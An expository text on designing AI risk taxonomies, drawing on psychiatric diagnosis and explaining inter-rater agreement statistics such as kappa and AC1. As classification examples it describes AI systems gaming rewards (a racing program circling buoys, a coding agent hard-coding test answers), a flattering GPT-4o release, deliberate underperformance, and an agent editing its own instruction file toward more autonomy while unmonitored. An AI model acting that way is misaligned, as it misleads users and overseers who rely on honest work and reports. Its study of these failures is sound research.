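AI taxonomies differ widely in how many categories they have. The most detailed of the four below is the AI Risk Taxonomy, or AIR 2024, from *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024). It draws its risks from government rules in the European Union, the United States and China, and from AI companies' policies.

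Another comes from AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes how volunteers developed AIAAIC's list of harms. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* gives the size of the Eticas taxonomy.

| Taxonomy | What it sorts | Categories at each level, broad to narrow |
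|---|---|---|
| MIT Domain Taxonomy | Risks | 7, 24 |
| AIAAIC | Harms | 9, 69 |
| Eticas | Risks and the tests for them | 10, 21, 70 |
| AIR 2024 | Risks named in rules and policies | 4, 16, 45, 314 |

The 314 narrow categories in AIR 2024 are risks that a law or company policy explicitly mentions. They help compliance officers check whether any rule covers a particular risk. But being mentioned in a rule doesn't show that raters can tell all 314 apart, because the people who wrote the rules had no reason to test that.

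People can use a taxonomy with several levels for different jobs. Allaham and colleagues compared news coverage across 27 countries using only six broad categories, three of which have nearly the same names as top-level categories in AIR 2024. A tester deciding which prompts to write would need much finer categories.

#### Overlapping harms

AIAAIC's specific harms overlap on purpose, and a rater can choose several for one incident. "Personal health deterioration" covers harm to an individual, and "damage to public health" covers harm to a community. If a chatbot's bad advice makes thousands of people ill, both apply.

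This is similar to comorbidity, and an analyst can misread it in the same way. Some incidents involve two separate harms, as when a driverless car injures a cyclist and its maker then leaks her medical records. But in the chatbot case, the two labels describe the same illnesses on different scales. Adding up the labels would count two harms in each case. It's safer to report the number of incidents next to the number of harms.

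Narrow categories also need a lot of cases. Between February and April 2024, AIAAIC's volunteers made over 1,000 annotations, but on only 39 incidents. The published taxonomy has 69 specific harms, so many of them probably came up in one or two incidents at most. Abercrombie and colleagues expect to add more specific harms, which would leave even fewer cases per harm.

#### 648 cells for 1,725 risks

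Combining the MIT Repository's two taxonomies creates the same problem. The Causal Taxonomy has three questions with three possible answers each, which gives 27 combinations. Crossing these with the 24 subdomains gives 27 × 24 = 648 cells. The Repository's 1,725 risks would average about 2.7 per cell, even fewer than the 3.6 patients per combination in Fried and Nesse's study.

The real distribution is uneven. Slattery and colleagues report that "lack of capability or robustness" accounted for 9% of the 1,612 risks in the 2025 version, or about 145. "Competitive dynamics" accounted for 1%, or about 16, too few to put one in each of its 27 cells.

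Small numbers are especially misleading for trends. Suppose a team sorted real incidents into the same 648 cells and each cell averaged three incidents a year. If nothing changed and the incidents were independent, each cell would have about a 1 in 12 chance of containing six or more the next year. The team would see incidents at least double in roughly 54 cells and might investigate all of them.

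People can use fewer than the full 648 cells. Crossing the seven domains only with whether a human or an AI system caused the risk gives 21 cells, averaging 82 risks each.

### What merging does to kappa

Merging categories can raise or lower kappa, depending on which ones raters confuse. Suppose two raters sort chatbot replies into hate speech, harassment and leaked personal data. They always recognise leaked data but often disagree about whether a reply is hate speech or harassment.

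| | Rater B: hate speech | Rater B: harassment | Rater B: leaked data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: hate speech** | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| **Rater A: harassment** | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| **Rater A: leaked data** | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 240 of the 300 replies, or 80%. Each rater uses each label a third of the time, so they would agree on a third of the replies by chance (3 × 1/3 × 1/3). With the formula from the background section, kappa is (0.80 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.70.

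An analyst could now merge two of the categories without asking the raters to do anything again:

| Categories | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three separate | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Hate speech merged with harassment | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harassment merged with leaked data | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The raters disagreed only over whether a reply was hate speech or harassment, so merging those two labels removes every disagreement. Merging harassment with leaked data lowers kappa, because it resolves none of the disagreements and creates a label that covers two-thirds of the replies, which makes agreement by chance more likely.

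The first merger could still be a bad idea, even with a kappa of 1.00. A country might ban hate speech but allow most harassment, and a company operating there would need to know which one it had. An analyst could even merge all three categories into "bad reply". The raters would then agree on everything, but so would two people who hadn't read the replies, and kappa would be undefined (zero divided by zero).

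Raters should record the narrow label if they have time. An analyst can merge two categories in seconds, but splitting one category into two later means rereading all the replies.

### A rule for splitting

These examples suggest splitting a category only if it meets three conditions:

- Raters can tell the parts apart with the evidence they normally have.
- Each part has enough cases for what the user wants to do.
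- Someone would respond differently to each part.

Otherwise, it's better to keep the broad category.

Melancholic depression would meet the third condition if doctors could show that it needs different treatment from other kinds of depression. Inflammation may be a better way to divide depressed patients, because it could affect which drug a doctor chooses.

How many cases each category needs depends on what the taxonomy is used for. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) is a set of safety tests built on the 314 narrow categories of AIR 2024. Testers can write 20 prompts for every category, so 314 categories may be manageable. The AI Incident Database has around 1,700 incidents, which would average about five for each of those categories, and its editors can't create more.

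#### Hallucination

People call many kinds of false output "hallucination". A chatbot might give the wrong end date when it summarises a contract, invent a court case, or repeat a false claim from a web page it has looked up.

A rater with the full conversation and the chatbot's sources can tell these three errors apart by checking the contract, the court records or the web page. The remedies also differ. A developer could have software compare each summary with the original document, check every citation against a legal database, or restrict the chatbot to more reliable websites. All three are probably common enough to count, so a company reviewing its own chatbot should split the category. A rater who has only a news story saying that a chatbot "made something up" should keep the broad label, "false output".

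Splitting by the deeper cause is harder to justify, because a rater usually can't identify it from the answer. The cause belongs in the record's "suspected cause" field.

The MIT Domain Taxonomy shows that falling back on broad categories doesn't always resolve disagreement between raters. A wrong drug dose from a chatbot could count as "False or misleading information", in the misinformation domain, or as "Lack of capability or robustness", in the domain for system failures. Raters who confuse these two categories will still disagree if they use only the seven domains, just as merging harassment with leaked data didn't reduce the confusion with hate speech.

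Merging the two subdomains would also be a mistake, because the second includes cases such as a driverless car that can't see in fog. The raters need a written rule about which label takes priority.

#### Rare catastrophic risks

The requirement that a category have enough cases should not apply to catastrophes. Engineered pandemics, for example, should get their own category without waiting for 30 cases.

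The Repository puts cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm in one subdomain. Governments might prepare for an engineered pandemic by screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling vaccines. For an attack on a power grid, the priority would instead be to repair vulnerable software and keep backup systems ready. These responses differ enough to justify separate categories, even if no incident falls into one of them for decades.

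Raters should still be able to tell the categories apart, and a team can test this with written scenarios. One scenario might describe a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a virus, and another a model that seeks out a laboratory without being told to. Raters using the Repository would probably have trouble placing the terrorist. Its subdomain on dangerous capabilities includes developing weapons and allows for malicious users, so the terrorist could fit there as well as under weapons. As in the example of the wrong drug dose, the two subdomains belong to different domains.

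Near misses and failed safety tests can provide some real cases to classify. If a model gives a tester useful instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, a rater can file the result under engineered pandemics, as long as the rater also records that nobody was harmed.

This exception could let in a category for every imaginable disaster. To prevent that, a team could require a specific account of how the harm would happen and at least one precaution that the existing categories don't suggest. "AI causes a pandemic by helping someone design a virus" would qualify, but "AI causes an unknown disaster" would not, because nobody could say what to do about it.

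## Writing definitions that different raters apply alike

Raters can't tell from a name alone which cases belong in a category. Two engineers may both use the term "reward hacking", which means that an AI system earns its score without doing the task, and still disagree about whether it covers a chatbot that flatters users to get good ratings. Psychiatrists had similar trouble with depression until the 1970s, when a few of them began to write definitions as lists of signs, with a minimum number that a patient had to show.

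### From St. Louis to DSM-III

The idea came from Eli Robins, Samuel Guze and their colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis. Surís and colleagues write that the St. Louis group thought existing diagnoses rested more on clinical opinion than on research, and that it wanted criteria that made no assumptions about causes. The group published a set of criteria in 1972. *An insider's view of the new diagnostic and statistical manual* calls John Feighner, then a young resident, "lucky" because the criteria made his name famous.

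For a definite diagnosis of depression, the Feighner criteria required low mood, at least five of eight other signs, and an illness lasting at least a month. A patient with four of the eight had "probable" depression. *On the diagnostic and neurobiological origins of bipolar disorder* describes this definition as the direct predecessor of today's.

Spitzer then worked with Jean Endicott and Robins on the Research Diagnostic Criteria (1978), which expanded the Feighner criteria and, according to *Schizophrenia*, became the basis for DSM-III. For depression, they shortened the minimum duration to two weeks and added a requirement that the patient had sought help or was functioning worse.

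The DSM changed just as much:

| | DSM-II (1968): depressive neurosis | DSM-III (1980): major depressive episode |
|---|---|---|
| Signs | An excessive reaction of depression | Low mood or loss of interest, plus at least four of eight listed signs, such as poor sleep, fatigue and guilt |
| Cause | An inner conflict, or an event such as a loss | None required |
| Duration | Not stated | Nearly every day for at least two weeks |
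| Exclusions | Two other illnesses to tell it apart from | Schizophrenia and some related disorders, physical causes, and normal grief after a death |

The two entries show how the writing changed, though they don't cover exactly the same patients, because DSM-III kept the old name in brackets after a milder, longer-lasting disorder. Suppose a woman has been sad, tired and guilty for the three weeks since her husband left her, with little sleep or appetite. Under DSM-II, two clinicians who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about whether her reaction was excessive. With DSM-III, they would count her symptoms, check how long they had lasted and make the same diagnosis.

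Two raters who agree on a diagnosis might both be wrong. DSM-III made an exception for grief after a death but not after a divorce, so a divorced woman with enough symptoms would qualify for a diagnosis of depression even if most people thought her reaction was normal. The new criteria replaced the hard question of whether a patient has a disorder with the easier one of whether she has the listed symptoms, and the answers can differ. Chapter 1, "Use of the Manual," in *Desk Reference to the Diagnostic Criteria From DSM-5-TR* (2022) still warns clinicians that checking off symptoms is not sufficient for a diagnosis.

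The choice of signs can also distort a definition. *Psychiatry's contribution to the public stereotype of schizophrenia* describes how researchers dropped the symptoms that the psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler considered basic to the illness, because an interviewer needed a close understanding of the patient's language and thinking to detect them. Hallucinations and delusions were easier to detect because patients reported them, and these made up seven of the eight signs of schizophrenia in the Research Diagnostic Criteria.

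An AI team could make the same mistake with deception by counting only cases in which a model's written reasoning contains a plan to mislead someone. Raters would agree almost perfectly, but they would miss every case in which a model misled people without writing down a plan.

### All the signs or enough of them

A definition can require every sign on its list or only a minimum number of them. Requiring every sign keeps the cases alike, but raters will miss more cases when the evidence is incomplete.

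Suppose a category has five signs, a case has all five, and a rater has a 90% chance of spotting each one. If the definition requires all five, the rater will label the case correctly only 59% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself five times). If any four are enough, the figure rises to 92%, but cases with the same label can then have different signs, as with depression, which has 227 qualifying combinations of symptoms.

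DSM-III's definition of depression is a compromise in which every patient must have one core sign, but the other signs can vary within a set list. Empendium's *Key elements of the DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for common psychotic disorders* summarises the current criteria for schizophrenia, which are similar. A patient needs two of five symptoms, and at least one must be delusions, hallucinations or disorganised speech.

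"Shell Drift Syndrome", from *Model Medicine* (2026), is an AI category that requires every condition. It applies to AI agents that can edit the files containing their own instructions, and has four conditions:

- The agent is free to edit the files.
- It makes the changes itself.
- The changes build on each other in one direction.
- The people running the agent aren't monitoring them.

The first recorded case was an agent called Hazel_OC, which edited its personality file 12 times in 30 days, each time giving itself more autonomy or less deference.

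The last condition doesn't belong in the list. If Hazel_OC's owner had started reading the edits, the agent would no longer have had the syndrome, even though its behaviour would have been the same. Because monitoring affects how dangerous the drift is, a rater should record it in a separate field.

### Thresholds

The psychiatrist Daniel Carlat once asked Spitzer why a diagnosis of depression required five symptoms. Spitzer replied that the number came from consensus among the clinicians and researchers he had asked, and that four had seemed too few and six too many.

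Even an arbitrary minimum number of symptoms lets two hospitals compare their patients, but it causes trouble when people forget that someone chose it. The minimum for schizophrenia has changed repeatedly, from two of eight symptoms in the Research Diagnostic Criteria to one of six in DSM-III and two of five today.

AI testers can set a threshold as a rate because they can ask a model hundreds of questions, but they should expect some disagreement when the true rate is close to the threshold. Suppose two teams call a chatbot's errors "frequent" if it gives at least 5 false answers to 100 randomly chosen questions, and its true error rate is 5%. By chance, about 56% of such tests would reach the threshold and 44% would not, so the teams would give it different labels about half the time (2 × 0.56 × 0.44 = 0.49). If the true rate were 10%, they would disagree only about 5% of the time. Both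 teams should publish the number of false answers next to the label so that readers can see whether the disagreement matters.

Duration criteria also need adapting for AI. Two weeks of low mood helps a psychiatrist rule out a bad day, but elapsed time is less informative for a model, which a tester can run a thousand times in an afternoon. Checking whether the behaviour appears in different settings is more useful. *Model Medicine* adopted this test when revising its first case, in which the language model Mistral 7B behaved erratically in a survival game with scarce resources. The initial report classified the behaviour as a disorder. The revised version compares the game to a treadmill test, on which a healthy heart may beat irregularly, and treats the behaviour as a trait unless it continues in other settings and does real damage.

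### Exclusion rules

When a case fits two definitions, raters need to know whether to record both and, if not, which one takes priority. The Feighner criteria gave depression and mania priority over schizophrenia. According to *How “mood‐incongruent psychosis” was included under affective disorders in the DSM‐III*, a patient could be diagnosed with schizophrenia only if they had been ill for at least six months without fully recovering and had never had enough depressive or manic symptoms to qualify for a mood disorder.

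The rule seems to have come from Robins, who believed that schizophrenia was an illness in which patients deteriorated. He thought its course mattered more than the kind of delusions a patient had, since people with mood disorders could have the same delusions. The St. Louis group had avoided theories about causes, but their diagnosis of schizophrenia still depended on a theory about how the illness progressed.

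An exclusion rule works best if it depends on something a rater can check. The current rule for schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychosis with mood episodes, requires at least two weeks of delusions or hallucinations without a major mood episode. A clinician can ask the patient's family about that. The common DSM phrase "not better explained by another disorder" is much less helpful to the clinician.

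Raters of AI risks will often do better to record two labels. If a chatbot leaks a customer's address while insulting her, the company has two problems to fix, and a rule that let one label override the other would hide one of them. An exclusion rule is more useful when two labels describe the same problem. For example, if a chatbot gives the wrong drug dose, a team using the MIT Domain Taxonomy could decide that "False or misleading information" takes priority whenever the only fault is a false statement.

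### Residual categories

Some cases will fit no category. DSM-IV covered them with labels such as "eating disorder not otherwise specified", which let a doctor treat a patient and bill for it without misdiagnosing her with anorexia. The label was meant for leftover cases, but in 2005 Christopher Fairburn and Kristin Bohn estimated that about 60% of outpatients with eating disorders had this diagnosis.

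A large residual category usually means the other categories are too narrow. In DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association relaxed the criteria for anorexia and bulimia and made binge eating disorder a separate diagnosis, which moved many patients out of the residual category.

In the MIT AI Risk Repository, 31% of risks have their intent labelled "Other", which covers both unclear cases and cases that fit both of the main answers. This figure therefore doesn't show that the taxonomy needs a third kind of intent. A team could replace "Other" with three labels: "not enough evidence", "more than one fits" and "none fits". Only "none fits" points to a missing category. Many cases under "more than one fits" would suggest that raters need a priority rule or permission to use several labels.

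### Two manuals of AI disorders

Two groups have used the DSM as a model for classifying AI failures. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025) describes 32 dysfunctions, most of them with Latin names. A chatbot's invention of facts, for example, is called "Synthetic Confabulation", or *Confabulatio Simulata*. *Medicine for artificial intelligence* (2025) introduces DSA-1, the "Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of AI Disorders", which has 45 disorders in nine chapters. Its makers drafted it several times with help from language models, then edited it by hand. They acknowledge that they had no expert consensus and had not fully separated symptoms from diagnostic criteria.

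Neither manual has a residual category, so a rater who finds a new kind of failure would have to classify it under the closest disorder or leave it out.

Both can be tried on the same case. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the course, the program learned to circle three buoys endlessly, crashing and catching fire along the way, because circling earned a higher score.

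#### Inverse Reward Internalization

Watson and Hessami used the boat example in a small trial of their categories. Raters had to choose among three disorders, and the only one about pursuing the wrong goal in training was "Inverse Reward Internalization". The summary table describes it as misinterpreting or inverting the intended goals, with "covert pursuit of negated objectives".

The description doesn't fit the boat well. A rater could see that the boat never finished, but it wasn't trying to lose and did nothing covertly. It pursued exactly the points its makers had offered. The listed training causes, such as irony in the training data, don't fit either.

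A rater who searched for the term "reward hacking" would find it mentioned as a possible cause of a different disorder, "Terminal Value Rebinding", in which a system gradually reinterprets its goals but keeps using the same words for them. That description doesn't fit the boat, which never used words for its goals.

Watson and Hessami say they classify failures by behaviour, but they included a disorder in their manual only if it had a plausible and distinct cause. They rely partly on cause to separate "Parasymulaic Mimesis", in which a model has learned to imitate disturbed people, from "Personality Inversion", in which an "evil twin" persona emerges. A rater reading a single hateful reply couldn't tell which of the two had produced it.

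#### Goal Misalignment Disorder

Under DSA-1, the boat would probably have Goal Misalignment Disorder, proxy reward type. Medicine for AI's *Chapter D* bases this diagnosis on behaviour that clearly fails to meet human expectations despite "high internal reward scores". This criterion fits the boat much better, and OpenAI's engineers could have confirmed the diagnosis by comparing the score with the boat's position on the course.

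But someone using a finished chatbot can't see a reward score. The phrase "clearly fail to meet human expectations" also doesn't specify whose expectations count. And the definition includes a cause, a mismatch between the system's goals or reward function and what people intended, and the entry then repeats it as the presumed mechanism.

The entry has no exclusions either. One of its signs is that the AI keeps pursuing a misread goal after the user has corrected it. The next disorder in the chapter, Instruction Comprehension Deficit Disorder, has nearly the same sign. If a chatbot responds to a request for a summary by defending the article, and keeps doing so after the user corrects it, a rater could choose either disorder.

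Other entries have similar problems. Medicine for AI's *Chapter C* bases a diagnosis of Hallucination Disorder on outputs that "frequently" contain false information, without specifying a rate. It then divides the disorder into subtypes by mechanism, such as "retrieval-gap" hallucination, in which a model fills gaps in its knowledge because it can't look up the answer.

Medicine for AI's *Case Studies* gives this diagnosis to a reading list printed by the Chicago Sun-Times, because the model that wrote the list presented invented books as real and attributed them to real authors. This behavior supports the label "hallucination", but it isn't evidence of a retrieval gap.

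DSA-1 settles some overlaps between diagnoses by the order of its questions. In Medicine for AI's *Diagnostic Flowcharts and Decision Trees*, the rater asks whether small changes to the input badly distort the output before asking whether the model takes metaphors literally. A model with both problems gets only the first diagnosis. Two raters would follow the same path, but an engineer reading the diagnosis might never learn that the model also takes metaphors literally.

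Jeong (2026), in *M-CARE*, instead wants to group AI disorders by mechanism, because the same failure can need different treatments depending on its cause. But by Jeong's own four-level scale of evidence, only one of the 20 published cases rests on a controlled experiment, and nobody has independently replicated any of them. This evidence is too weak to support categories based on mechanisms.

#### Borrowed psychiatric names

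A psychiatric name can help if the clinical idea behind it is borrowed too. *The Character of Confabulation* compares two models with the same accuracy, one that refuses two-thirds of questions and one that confidently makes up answers to two-thirds. To tell such models apart, the paper borrows a 1987 distinction between patients who spontaneously invent elaborate stories and those who give short wrong answers when questioned. It turns this distinction into three measurements that a computer can make and that would be just as useful under a plainer name.

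Other names imply things nobody has observed. Watson and Hessami emphasise that their comparison is only an analogy, but they describe "Covert Capability Concealment" as hiding abilities "due to perceived fear of repercussions". A tester can show that a model scored lower than it could have, but can't show that it was afraid.

The further an AI category departs from the human disorder it is named after, the more misleading the name becomes. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) lists depressive symptoms for AI but leaves out disturbed sleep, which an AI can't have, and apathy, because a lack of emotion is normal for an AI. Someone who heard that a chatbot was "depressed" would probably assume it had both symptoms.

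*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) sets out what researchers would have to show to claim more than a resemblance between an AI agent's state and a human disorder. They would have to show that a particular history changed the model, that only a process shared with people could explain the change, and that this process was the one they named rather than a rival. The paper finds that no study describing a language model's state in psychiatric terms has produced such a state.

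"AI psychosis" usually refers to delusions that people develop while using chatbots. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) criticises one definition that covers any psychiatric symptoms that begin or get worse after intense or prolonged use of AI. A man who became more anxious after a month of late-night chats with a chatbot would meet that definition even if he had no delusions.

A plain description of the behaviour, such as "invented a source", avoids these problems.

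### A sample definition of reward hacking

The boat case needs a definition that a rater can apply without guessing what the system wanted. One possible version is:

*Reward hacking: an AI system gets credit on a measure of success without doing the task that the measure was meant to track.* All four signs are required:

1. A written source, such as the user's request or the developer's design, describes the task.
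2. A score, test or rating gave the system credit.
3. A check that doesn't rely on that measure shows that the system didn't do the task.
4. The rater can point to something the system did that earned the credit without helping with the task.

The label has two exclusions. It doesn't apply if the instructions asked for the highest score by any means, because then the score was the task. It also doesn't apply if a test missed an ordinary error. For instance, a program might pass because no test included the negative numbers that make it crash. The rater should record the error as a lack of capability and note that the test was weak.

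A rater can add other labels, such as "false output" if the system also told the user that it had finished. If there is no evidence for one of the signs, the rater should write "suspected" and name the missing sign. One run is enough to label an incident, but anyone describing a model's general behaviour should report how many runs out of 100 met the definition.

The boat is a clear case. Its makers wanted it to finish the race, but it earned points from the game by circling the buoys and never finished.

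A second clear case would be a coding agent that has to repair a sorting program. The agent finds the ten lists that the tests use and writes code that recognises each one and returns its stored answer. All ten tests pass, but the program fails on an eleventh list, and the rater can point to the stored answers as evidence.

The borderline case is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users and agreed with their mistakes. Jeong notes that different people called this sycophancy, an alignment failure, reward hacking and over-optimisation. OpenAI instructed its models in published guidelines not to flatter users, so there was a written task, and the model was obviously failing at it. OpenAI later said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, so there was also a score.

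The fourth sign is missing because an outsider can't tell whether flattery earned the credit. An engineer at OpenAI could test this by comparing how the training signal scores flattering and honest answers to the same questions. Until someone publishes that comparison, a rater should record "sycophancy" as the observed behaviour and "reward hacking, suspected: sign 4" beside it.

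## Calculating agreement between raters

A team can test its definitions by asking two or more raters to label the same cases separately. In the background section's example, two raters agreed on 90 of 100 reports and scored a kappa of 0.80, but each had said yes to half the reports. Few AI harms are that common, and 90% agreement is much less impressive for a rare harm.

### The effect of prevalence

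Suppose the raters read another 100 incident reports and judge whether each incident injured a child. Each rater says yes for 10 reports, and they again agree on 90 of the 100.

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: yes** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Rater A: no** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

If both raters handed out their answers blindly, they would both say yes on 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 of the reports and both say no on 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and

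kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44

Raters who nearly always say no would agree most of the time even if they read nothing. Answering without reading would have produced 18 disagreements, and these raters had 10, only 44% fewer.

The raters flagged 15 reports between them but agreed on only 5. A researcher using these labels to study injured children would get a list of ten incidents from either rater, and half of each list would be missing from the other.

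Raw agreement alone can't show how much raters agree beyond chance. In *LITMUS*, Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark 50 results from a system that identifies the risks of AI products as "correct", "incorrect" or "unclear". Pairs of experts agreed 72% of the time on average, which the team considered reasonable. If the experts used the three answers equally often, 72% agreement would give a kappa of 0.58. If they answered "correct" 80% of the time and split the rest evenly between the other two answers, the same agreement would give a kappa of 0.18.

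### The dispute over low kappas

Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, called this combination a paradox. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives an extreme example. Two raters judge whether 125 people have some trait. They both say yes for 118 people and disagree about the other 7. Raw agreement is 94%, but a close relative of kappa is −0.03, slightly worse than chance. Gwet thinks anyone would expect such raters to be highly reliable.

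However, whenever one rater said that a person lacked the trait, the other said that the person had it, so the study gives no reason to trust a "no" from either.

Other statisticians think kappa should be low in such cases. Kraemer and colleagues wrote in 2002 that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the cases are nearly all alike (quoted in Moons and Vandervieren, 2023, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one-or-more (hierarchical) nominal categories*). De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, compare this to weighing people. A scale that is off by half a kilogram works well for telling most adults apart but poorly for comparing newborn babies.

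For categories, kappa also depends on how common each category is. Suppose two raters check chatbot replies for hate speech, and each is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. They will agree on 82% of replies (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), regardless of how many contain hate speech. If half do, their kappa will be 0.64. If only 5% do, it will be 0.25, even though the raters are just as accurate.

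The lower figure reflects a real difficulty. Among 1,000 replies that include 50 examples of hate speech, each rater would flag 45 of those examples and 95 harmless replies, so about two-thirds of each rater's flags would be wrong.

Kappa is therefore a fair measure of how well raters separate the cases in a particular sample, but a poor measure of their skill. Comparing kappas from two studies is risky if the category was much rarer in one of them.

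#### Agreement on "yes" and agreement on "no"

De Vet and colleagues think kappa answers the wrong question for a clinician, who wants to know how likely a colleague is to agree. They recommend reporting agreement separately for each answer:

positive agreement = 2 × both yes / (2 × both yes + disagreements)

negative agreement = 2 × both no / (2 × both no + disagreements)

For the injured children, positive agreement is 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.50 and negative agreement is 170 / (170 + 10) = 0.94. Positive agreement of 0.50 means that when one rater says yes, there is a 50% chance that the other does too. In the background section's example, both figures are 0.90.

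These figures are easier to understand than kappa, and they show which answer raters agree on less. But they don't correct for chance. Two raters who each say yes at random to 90% of cases will have a positive agreement of about 0.90.

#### When one rater always says yes

Kappa can also be uninformative. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to summarise Reddit posts about AI harms. Two researchers checked 100 of the summaries and, after settling their disagreements, accepted 96 as complete.

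If two researchers check the same 100 summaries, and one accepts all of them while the other rejects 4, they agree on 96%. Kappa is still 0, because someone who accepted every summary without reading it would agree with the second researcher just as often. The sample has too few bad summaries to show whether the researchers can recognise one, so the result doesn't show that they are careless. Adding more bad summaries would fix this.

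#### Raters with different habits

Kappa has another odd property, which *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* demonstrates mathematically.

The 2010 proof shows that, at the same raw agreement, raters who use a label equally often get a lower kappa than raters who don't. Suppose two raters agree on 80 of 100 reports. If each applies the label to 80 reports, kappa is 0.38. If one applies it to 90 and the other to 70, kappa is 0.41. The effect is small here, but it is a good reason to publish how often each rater used each label.

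### Gwet's AC1

Gwet proposed a statistic called AC1 to avoid low values for rare categories. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For a yes-or-no question, with p as the average share of "yes" answers,

chance agreement = 2 × p × (1 − p)

For the injured children, chance agreement is 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88, twice the kappa. When p is 0.50, the two statistics are equal. With more than two categories, chance agreement is the sum of p × (1 − p) over all categories, divided by one less than the number of categories.

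Gwet assumes that raters know the answer in some cases and guess yes or no at random in the rest. They can agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and then they agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from their answers. Raters who guess at random say yes about half the time, so the estimate is highest when p, the share of yes answers, is 0.50 and falls as p moves towards 0 or 1.

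That estimate is hard to accept for common categories. In the background section's example, it implies that at least one rater was guessing on every report, yet the raters agreed on 90% of them.

*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) raises the more serious objection that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2 × p × (1 − p), is how often two independent raters would be expected to disagree. AC1 can therefore be high even when the raters' answers are unrelated. The table applies this argument to pairs of raters who each say yes to 10 of 100 reports.

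| How the raters answer | Both yes | Both no | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They flag the same 10 reports | 10 | 90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| They share half of their flags | 5 | 85 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| They answer blindly | 1 | 81 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| They never flag the same report | 0 | 80 | 0.80 | −0.11 | 0.76 |

An AC1 of 0.76 for raters who never flag the same report would badly mislead anyone who cares about the flagged reports. Gwet argues that AC1 is closer than kappa to the true reliability, but Vach and Gerke reply that he defined "true" using his own model of how raters guess.

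For most AI risks, the purpose of classifying cases is to find the rare "yes", so kappa with positive agreement is the better choice. A team can add AC1 as a check. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) advises choosing the main statistic in advance, since a team that chooses afterwards may be tempted to pick the most flattering one.

### Choosing a statistic for other designs

The kappa used so far is Cohen's kappa, which suits two raters who each choose one label per case from an unordered list. Other designs need other statistics. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, reviews many of them, and these are the most useful for risk taxonomies:

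| Design | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Two raters, unordered labels | Cohen's kappa |
| Two raters, ordered labels such as severity | Weighted kappa |
| Three or more raters, with the same number of labels for every case | Fleiss' kappa |
| Any number of raters, with some labels missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Several labels per case | Kappa for each label, or alpha with a measure of overlap |

#### Ordered scales

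If one rater calls a harm "minor" and another calls it "severe", they disagree more than if the second had called it "moderate". Cohen's kappa treats both disagreements alike. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, usually with quadratic weights, for which *PrivDev* (2026) gives the formula:

credit = 1 − (levels apart / greatest possible number of levels apart)²

On a three-level scale, raters get a credit of 1 for the same label, 0.75 for labels one level apart and 0 for labels two levels apart. Weighted kappa is then (observed credit − chance credit) / (1 − chance credit).

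Suppose two raters grade 90 incidents on a three-level scale, each using every level 30 times, and agree on 70. Cohen's kappa is 0.67, whichever levels they disagree on. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for close grades. With quadratic weights, agreement gets a credit of 1, a disagreement between neighbouring levels gets 0.75, and one between "minor" and "severe" gets 0. The average credit expected by chance is 0.67. If all 20 disagreements are between neighbouring levels, the average credit is 0.94 and weighted kappa is 0.83. If all 20 are between "minor" and "severe", the average credit is 0.78 and weighted kappa is 0.33.

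The choice of weights affects the result. With linear weights, which give half credit for labels one level apart on this scale, the two figures would be 0.75 and 0.50. Both kinds of weight assume the levels are evenly spaced, so a team that considers the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" much bigger than the step from "negligible" to "minor" should set its own weights before the raters begin.

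#### Several raters and missing labels

To calculate Fleiss' kappa for three or more raters, the analyst finds the fraction of all pairs of raters who agree on each case, then averages those fractions over all cases. To estimate chance agreement, the analyst pools all the raters' answers, finds each label's share of the total, and adds up the squares of those shares.

For example, three raters judge whether each of ten chatbot replies is harassment. They all say yes to three replies and no to five. They split on the other two: two raters say yes to the first, and one says yes to the second. On each split reply, only one of the three pairs of raters agrees, so observed agreement is (8 + 1/3 + 1/3) / 10 = 0.87. The raters say yes 12 times out of 30, or 40%, so chance agreement is 0.40² + 0.60² = 0.52, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.72.

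Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of labels for every case. Volunteers often skip some, and Krippendorff's alpha allows for that:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If one of three raters skips a reply, the analyst can still compare the other two raters' labels. If only one rater labelled the reply, the analyst leaves it out because there is no second label to compare. The analyst must not count a blank as a "no", because the rater never made that judgement.

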